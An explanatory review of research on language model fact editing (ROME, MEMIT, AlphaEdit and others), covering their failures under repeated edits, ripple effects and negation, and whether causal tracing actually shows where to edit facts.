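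ROME worked well for up to 10 edits and began to degrade at around 32. After 10,000 edits in a row, it scored about 50% on everything, no better than guessing between two answers. Fine-tuning got a respectable overall score but damaged the model's writing. A measure of variety in its text fell from 622 to 294, a sign of heavy repetition. With MEMIT, the same measure was 620.

MEMIT's edits also affected other subjects. They lowered specificity in GPT-J by nearly 10 points, whereas a single ROME edit in GPT-2 XL lowered it by less than three.

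MEMIT can also insert true facts. After 10,000 edits from zsRE, GPT-J gave the new answer to 96.7% of the edited questions and 89.7% of their paraphrases. Meng and colleagues also used MEMIT to insert the constellations of 289 stars into GPT-J, raising its accuracy from 53% to 86%.

### Answering ordinary questions

CounterFact's two-answer scores don't measure whether an edited model will give the new answer when asked. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected 19,249 questions from three public question-answering datasets. They used six editing methods to correct a model's wrong answers, one edit at a time, and had another language model judge the new answers. The methods corrected an average of 38.5% of the errors in Llama-2-7b-chat, whereas editing methods score about 96% in the usual tests.

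GRACE and WISE, two methods that keep edits in added modules, lower this average because they corrected 1.2% and 21.6% of the errors. ROME corrected 58.5%, MEMIT 55.2% and a form of fine-tuning 61.1%.

Much of the gap comes from how the usual tests handle answers longer than one token. They feed the model the correct answer so far and score only its next token, so an early mistake cannot lead to others. They also cut the answer off at the correct length, which hides the fact that many edited models gave the right answer and then failed to stop. When asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one kept repeating "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen". When Yang and colleagues let Llama-3-8B finish its answers to bare questions, MEMIT's success rate fell from 88.6% to 46.1%.

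A model can learn an edited fact and still fail to stop generating text after stating it, so these figures probably understate how often the edits worked. On CounterFact, ROME and MEMIT still scored between 80% and 89% under the realistic conditions.

### Damage from repeated edits

MEMIT made its 10,000 edits in one batch, but facts change one at a time. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) edited GPT-J and GPT-2 XL with one CounterFact record after another. Along the way, they checked whether the earlier edits still held and how well the model performed on four ordinary language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive.

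With ROME, the model gradually lost earlier edits and got worse at the tasks used to test it. Then, somewhere between 100 and 1,000 edits, a single edit made it lose almost all the earlier ones, fail every task and stop responding properly to new edits. With MEMIT, GPT-J took about 1,400 edits before this happened, and it lost roughly a third as many facts over that period as with ROME.

Gupta and colleagues suggest that the edited layers gradually drift until the rest of the network can no longer use their output. But gradual drift doesn't explain why some ROME edits ruined the model even when the researchers made them before any others. Such an edit moved the weights about 400 times as far as a normal one. The researchers found no such edits with MEMIT.

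The original ROME code computed its keys inconsistently, so Yang and colleagues used a corrected version, but models edited with it still collapsed. After 1,000 successive edits, models edited with ROME or MEMIT answered at most 0.2% of the questions correctly, compared with an average of 40.5% for fine-tuning.

Later editing methods mostly aim to preserve what the model already stores. In *AlphaEdit* (2024), Fang and colleagues restrict each update to directions that the old keys do not use, so it has almost no effect on the layer's output for those keys. For example, if all the old keys lie along (1, 0), the update may change only how the matrix responds to (0, 1). AlphaEdit also protects the keys of earlier edits.

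*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit differ in how they weight errors on new and old facts in the same least-squares problem. Infinite weight on errors on the new facts gives ROME's exact constraint, infinite weight on errors on the old facts gives AlphaEdit's restriction, and MEMIT lies in between. In tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AlphaEdit clearly outperformed MEMIT when edits arrived one at a time, but both had failed by 2,000 edits, whereas a single batch of 10,000 still worked.

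The reason, they argue, is that the changes to the weights build up. In the worst case, the weights grow in proportion to the number of edits if each update ignores the earlier ones, and with its logarithm if each update protects the earlier keys. Their own method makes the weights after every edit equal to those that one batch would have produced. With equal weight on old and new facts, the update for a new pair (k, v) amounts to

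W_new = W + (v − Wk)kᵀA⁻¹

Here A is C₀ plus the sum of kkᵀ over every edit so far, including the new one. The method computes k and v with the unedited model, so errors in earlier edits do not affect later targets. The bound on weight growth then no longer depends on the number of edits. The method matches batch editing exactly only if the edited layers have independent targets, which they do not in the original MEMIT.

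On Qwen3-8B, the share of successful CounterFact edits fell only from 98.8% after 1,000 edits to 91.3% after 10,000. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 72.5% to 70.5%. This largely solves collapse, but the edits generalized to only 49.0% of paraphrases, and the model kept its original answer on 8.8% of unrelated prompts.

That last figure is hard to interpret because measures of specificity are unreliable. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, tested an unedited Llama-3 model on zsRE's specificity questions. Only about 33% of its answers agreed with the dataset's, and of those, just 0.5% passed a strict word-for-word test. The two-answer comparison in CounterFact has the opposite fault. It misses any change that doesn't favour the new answer, so MEMIT's 10-point loss of specificity may understate the damage.

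### Consequences that do not follow

If Rishi Sunak replaces Boris Johnson as British prime minister, the prime minister's spouse changes too. In *MQuAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested whether edited models make such inferences. They built chains of two to four facts, edited one or more facts in each chain, and asked a question that depended on the whole chain. They kept only chains whose unedited facts GPT-J could recall. They used ChatGPT to write three versions of each question and accepted a correct answer to any of the three.

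Before editing, GPT-J answered 40.5% of the questions correctly. After edits that changed the correct answers, it answered 7.0% correctly with MEMIT and 7.4% with ROME. Yet after MEMIT edits, it could recall every individual fact in the chain in 91.3% of cases.

One of their examples suggests why. The edits make James Watt the creator of the film *WALL-E* and move the University of Glasgow to Beijing. The test question is where the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator has its headquarters. The question doesn't mention the University of Glasgow, so the key that ROME or MEMIT attached to that name may never arise in the edited layers. If so, having the model write out the intermediate steps should help, because that puts the name into the text. With this kind of prompt, ROME's score rose to 19.9% and MEMIT's to 11.8%, both still far below the unedited model's 39.5%.

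Zhong and colleagues also tested a system, MeLLo, that leaves the model's weights unchanged. It stores the edits in a searchable list, splits each question into simpler ones and checks every intermediate answer against the list. With GPT-J, MeLLo scored 38.9%, but its score fell to 14.2% when the list held the edits for 3,000 questions at once. MEMIT's score fell to 5.4% with the same number of edits.

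Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested a wider range of consequences with 4,000 edits. They counted only successful edits, and only questions whose answers the model had known beforehand. Average accuracy for ROME, MEMIT and MEND ranged from 38% to 66%. Edits usually carried over to other names for the subject, with at least 86.8% accuracy. The results for GPT-2 XL on four other tests were much worse:

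| Test, with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences: the new sibling also has Prince as a sibling | 39.1 | 26.5 | 29.0 |
| Facts about the new object: the professions of Prince's siblings | 17.0 | 37.9 | 35.3 |
| Indirect descriptions: the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 13.6 | 37.7 | 39.1 |
| Other facts about the subject: Prince's mother stays the same | 34.4 | 37.6 | 39.1 |

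The last row shows damage that CounterFact cannot detect, because CounterFact's specificity prompts are about other subjects. Editing one fact about Prince often changed the model's answers about other parts of his life.

The models' limited reasoning can explain only part of this. When Cohen and colleagues put the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", LLaMA's average score was 29 points higher than when ROME had written the fact into the model's weights. Niu and colleagues also found that ROME's edits failed on reversed and synonymous statements.

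### Edits that ignore the word "not"

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, used a simpler test that requires no chain of facts. After editing a model to make English the mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux, they prompted it with "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", to which "English" would be a wrong answer. They also made the reverse edit, that her mother tongue is *not* English, and used the same prompt without "not". They tested nine methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, with 2,000 edits in batches of 100.

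The table gives the percentage of cases in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct, edited with MEMIT, produced the edit's target word ("English" in the example).

| Dataset | Ordinary edit, ordinary prompt | Ordinary edit, negated prompt | Negated edit, ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 81.5 |
| zsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 83.5 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 79.0 |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 43.6 |

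The other methods had the same problem. On CounterFact, all nine methods produced the target word after 67% to 77% of the negated prompts. AlphaEdit, at 73.1%, did slightly worse than MEMIT, so its protection of old knowledge had not made the new knowledge more meaningful. Liu and colleagues write that every method collapsed on all four datasets, but their figures for Wiki-Counterfact do not support this, since the nine methods produced the target word after only 4% to 8% of the negated prompts there.

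They compare editing to an adversarial attack, in which someone finds a small, meaningless change to an input that makes a model produce a chosen output. This is plausible because ROME and MEMIT change what the model computes at "Darrieux", before it processes "is" or "is not". Both methods choose the change only for how strongly it promotes "English" after one kind of prompt, and nothing in the procedure penalizes a change that promotes "English" everywhere.

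However, some of the effect may come from language models' ordinary weakness with negation. A model that learned in training that Darrieux's mother tongue is French might also continue "is not" with "French". Blaming editing for the whole effect would require evidence that models handle negation better for facts they learned in training.

The researchers also turned each edited fact into a statement and asked the model whether it was true. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, edited with MEMIT, gave the new answer to 93.4% of the ordinary CounterFact prompts but judged only 37.3% of the statements correctly. On Wiki-Counterfact, the figures were 58.0% and 13.6%. Both true-or-false accuracies are below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that the model often relied on the old fact. An edit could fail this test without being a meaningless shortcut. Elhelo and colleagues found that the same fact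 can depend on different parts of a model in different question formats, so an edit made through one format may not reach the others.

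## Whether locating a fact shows where to edit it

Causal tracing finds that certain layers matter when a model recalls a fact, and ROME changes the fact by changing weights in those layers. Meng and colleagues inferred in 2022 that the model stores the fact there. They took the match between tracing and editing in GPT-2 XL as evidence that they understood "not only *where* factual associations are stored, but also *how*".

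That comparison used averages over many facts. If the argument is right, it should also hold for individual facts, so that a fact with a strong trace at layer 5 is easier to rewrite at layer 5 than a fact with a weak trace there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this prediction in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*

### A fact-by-fact test

Hase and colleagues used GPT-J, which has 28 layers. They started with about a tenth of CounterFact and kept the 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, so that there was some knowledge to locate. For each fact, they restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time and measured how much of the lost probability came back:

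Tracing effect = (P_restored − P_corrupted) / (P_clean − P_corrupted)

P is the probability of the true answer. A value of 0 means that restoring the outputs did nothing, and 1 means that it repaired all the damage. They then used ROME to write a false answer at one layer at a time, trying nine layers between the first and the last, and scored each edit by how far it raised the false answer's probability:

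Rewrite score = (P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)

For example, suppose an edit changes the model's location for the Autonomous University of Madrid to Sweden, and the probability of "Sweden" rises from 0.02 to 0.90. The score is 0.88 / 0.98, or about 0.90.

At layer 6, where ROME usually edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so facts with stronger traces at that layer were, if anything, slightly harder to rewrite there. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Many facts had their strongest traces at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet edits at layer 6 had an average rewrite score of 99%.

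Hase and colleagues also pooled the edits from all layers to see what best predicted the rewrite score. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, only 0.1 percentage points more than the choice of layer alone.

### Was there anything left to explain?

The 94.7% is less impressive than it looks because ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last. Almost all the variation between layers is therefore the difference between layer 28 and the rest. When nearly every edit succeeds, it is hard to predict from any measurement which ones will, so tracing might fail this test even if it finds where GPT-J stores its facts.

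However, tracing did little better on measures with more room to vary, such as how well an edit carried over to paraphrases. When Hase and colleagues edited a single layer by constrained fine-tuning, the choice of layer explained 6.1% of the variance in this score, and adding the tracing effect raised the figure to 6.3%. Tracing helped somewhat more with ROME, raising the figure from 27.9% to 30.3%. But these percentages don't show the direction of the relationship. When the researchers averaged the scores for rewriting, paraphrases and specificity, ROME's results at most layers were slightly worse for facts with stronger tracing effects.

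They reached the same conclusion with GPT-2 XL, with questions from zsRE, and with tracing effects measured only at the last subject token. It also held when they replaced causal tracing with a method that sets MLP outputs to zero and measures the damage. Most facts might be spread over so many layers that editing any layer would affect part of them, so they also tested 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. Tracing still added only 0.2 points.

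The high success rate weakens the original argument. If ROME can write a false answer at almost any layer, its success at layer 6 is not evidence that the old fact was stored there, even if causal tracing located facts perfectly.

### Making the edit more like the trace

Writing a new fact may be the wrong test, since a new answer need not go where the old one was. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other editing tasks. With the university in Madrid as the example, they were:

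- **Tracing Reversal:** make the model give the answer it gave when noise hid the university's name.
- **Fact Erasure:** make "Spain" less likely.
- **Fact Amplification:** make "Spain" even more likely than it already is.
- **Fact Forcing:** add noise to the university's name, as in causal tracing, and edit the weights so that the model answers "Spain" anyway.

The table shows how much the tracing effect added, in percentage points, to the variance in rewrite score explained by the choice of layer. Error Injection is the original task of writing a false fact.

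| Task | Fine-tuning, one layer | Fine-tuning, five layers | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Tracing Reversal | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Fact Erasure | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Fact Amplification | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Fact Forcing | 2.7 | 3.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The erasure result is perhaps the most surprising, because knowing where a fact is ought to help with deleting it. Only Fact Forcing showed a clear link between tracing results and editing success, and only with fine-tuning. Hase and colleagues attribute the link to the noise in the input, since changing the target answer, or lowering a probability instead of raising it, made little difference in the other tasks. Their explanation makes sense because in Fact Forcing the edit has to repair the same damage that causal tracing repairs by restoring a clean state.

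But the task has little practical use, because nobody needs to correct a model's answers about names hidden by noise. Even on this task, the researchers found that always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the trace to choose the layer.

### Many layers could hold the same fact

Hase and colleagues still credit causal tracing with revealing the role of the last subject token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. They add that testing this fact by fact would give stronger evidence.

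Later work suggests that even this finding depends partly on the method and the model. Zhang and Nanda compared the total effects of restoring MLP outputs at the last subject token and at the middle tokens of the subject's name. When they swapped subjects, the last token's effect was 4.33 times as large if they measured the answer's probability, but 1.22 times as large if they measured the difference between the model's raw scores for the right and wrong answers. In DiffuGPT-m, a small diffusion language model, Park and Jo found the strongest trace at the first subject token, but edits succeeded 91% of the time at the last subject token and 62% at the first.

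Hase and colleagues propose that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do", which would explain why edits work at layers where tracing finds little. Each layer adds to the hidden state, so a large enough change at one layer might override what five or ten others contribute. They find this surprising because rearranging a transformer's layers usually does great damage, which suggests that it matters where information enters. They leave the hypothesis for others to test.

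The best layer to edit also depends on the goal of the edit. Hase and colleagues measured how much each edit disturbed the model's general description of the subject, such as whether the model still described an island as an island after an edit to its location. Editing later layers generally worked better on this measure, which was mostly the opposite of the pattern for the other scores.

Two studies from 2026 show how much the agreement between tracing and editing can vary. In one, Park and Jo applied an edit at different layers of two larger diffusion models and compared its average success at each layer with the average tracing effect. The rank correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits kept working in later layers after the tracing effects had faded. The choice of tracing method does not seem to explain the low correlation, because two other ways of locating facts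 in Dream each had a correlation of 0.98 with causal tracing.

Tracing results can evidently correlate very strongly with editing results, but the only way to find out whether they do in a given model is to try the edits. The 0.98 correlation is between averages, so it does not show that tracing a particular fact in LLaDA reveals the best place to edit it.

The layer that tracing identifies for a fact can change with the wording of the prompt, as Benz and colleagues found with prompts about the Eiffel Tower. For Elon Musk's birthplace, tracing identified layer 7, although their edit at layer 17 had worked, and editing layer 7 gave similar results. Benz and colleagues treat these single cases as a reason for further study.

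### Random locations that work just as well

Hase and colleagues compared different layers. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) compared carefully chosen locations with random ones. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads.

The experiment began with an existing method called inference-time intervention, which trains a simple classifier on each head's output to distinguish true answers from false ones. The method picks the 16 heads where the classifier is most accurate and shifts their outputs in the direction that separates true answers from false ones. This made the model's answers more truthful, while the same procedure at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. This appears to be good evidence that the chosen heads encode truthfulness.

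However, the method uses the same activations to choose the heads and to design the edits. A head where the classifier does badly may also get a poor edit, which would make it look unimportant. Wang and Veitch therefore searched for the best possible edit at each set of heads by training a small update, restricted to those heads, to make true answers more likely than false ones.

With these better edits, 16 random heads often worked as well as the 16 chosen ones, and about as well as an update to all the heads. The researchers then tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five matched the update to all the heads, though the classifier had not been especially accurate on any of these. The 16 chosen heads kept only a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions.

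Truthfulness is a general tendency rather than a single fact, and it may be easier to influence from many places. The experiment therefore doesn't show that facts such as the Space Needle's location aren't stored in a particular place. But it is relevant to ROME, which also uses gradient descent to find a change that produces the desired answer, because a powerful search can succeed at a location that played no special part in the original behaviour.

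### Facts planted in known places

In all these studies, nobody knows where the model stored the information, so if tracing fails to predict where edits work, it may be finding the wrong places. Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Storage Is Not Strategy* by planting invented facts in parameters they chose. They then tested whether knowing the location helped with unlearning, which means making a model forget something while keeping its other abilities.

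The score for locating facts ranked a place that held a fact above one that did not about 98% of the time. Yet the place that held the fact was the better place to intervene for only 17 of 36 facts, about what chance would give. Intervening through LoRA, which trains a small added update instead of changing the original weights directly, was better for 35 of the 36. As with GPT-J, a fixed rule about where to intervene was much more useful than information about the particular fact.

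The experiment is small, and a model may store planted facts differently from those it learns in ordinary training. Even so, poor localization is unlikely to explain the result.

*Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) describes a network with a purpose-built memory made of separate units called experts. When the network retrieved a fact, one expert carried 93% to 98% of the weight, and interventions on the wrong expert left recall intact. Showing that interventions elsewhere fail helps establish that a fact is in one place. The case for ROME lacks this evidence because ROME's edits succeed almost everywhere.

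### What changed in interpretability

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching, in which researchers copy part of a model's internal state from one run into another and see how the output changes. The idea predates ROME, but Meng and colleagues introduced the version that adds noise. In 2023, Zhang and Nanda described activation patching as a standard tool of interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Researchers were using it to study factual recall, arithmetic and grammar-like tasks, but there was little agreement on how to set it up.

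Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping in a similar name, wherever possible, instead of adding noise. They suspect that noise disrupts a model's normal workings, and one of their examples supports this. In a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", certain attention heads in GPT-2 Small normally give 58% of their attention to "Mary" and copy that name to the output. With noise on the second "John", they split their attention between the two names, with 26% on "Mary" and 21% on "John". Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" reversed the roles of the two names but left the mechanism working normally.

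The findings of Hase and colleagues also led researchers to look more closely at how recall works. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, cite the mismatch between tracing and editing as their motivation. They studied GPT-2 XL and GPT-J by blocking parts of the computation, and describe recall as a process with three steps:

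1. Early MLP layers add many associations to the hidden state at the last subject token. For "Iron Man", these include "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor".
2. Information about the relation, such as "is owned by", reaches the end of the prompt.
3. Attention in the upper layers uses the relation to pick out the right property of the subject and brings it to the end of the prompt.

Switching off a run of early MLP layers in GPT-2 XL cut the share of subject-related words among the hidden state's top predictions by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%. But attention picked out the answer more often than MLP layers did. In 68.2% of prompts, at least one attention layer's output had the final answer as its top prediction, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. Before attention picked out the answer, it ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's hidden state, so attention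 wasn't just copying it. In 30.2% of the cases where attention picked out the answer, an attention head's own weights linked the subject to the answer, so some factual information seems to be in attention as well. Reading hidden states as word predictions is only approximate, especially in early layers, but blocking attention to the subject also reduced the answer's probability by up to 60%.

This account helps explain why edits work in so many places. Any edit that adds "Paris" strongly enough to the Space Needle's hidden state before attention reads it could change the answer, wherever "Seattle" came from. The account doesn't explain as well why ROME still scored above 96% at layer 25 of GPT-J, where only three layers remain to read the result.

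These findings matter for AI safety because researchers hoped to use such methods to better "edit, control, and audit models", as Meng and colleagues wrote in the MEMIT paper. They also asked whether methods based on interpretability might become a common alternative to fine-tuning. An AI alignment grant from the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy supported the work on both ROME and MEMIT.

Editing a fact does not depend on finding where it is stored, since ROME works well even when causal tracing points to other layers. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) still cites ROME and MEMIT as strong evidence that local changes can edit at least some forms of knowledge, and Hase and colleagues' results don't contradict this. Auditing is more demanding, because someone who inspects a few layers to check what a model knows, or whether it has forgotten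 something dangerous, needs to be sure that the same information isn't available elsewhere in the model.

Hase and colleagues concluded that a better understanding of how models work may not always show how best to change them, though they thought it would probably help sometimes.

In more recent work, researchers call for clearer definitions of localization. Wang and Veitch point out that a successful edit trivially shows that a behaviour can be changed from the edited location. Monitoring a model's truthfulness through a few attention heads would require showing that only those heads matter, or at least that the behaviour depends on them. They accept that a standard between these two may be useful, but not one that a random location could meet. Qian and colleagues treat a fact's location as one piece of evidence about where to intervene, and choose which parameters to change by estimating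 how the planned update would affect both the target and the knowledge they want to keep.
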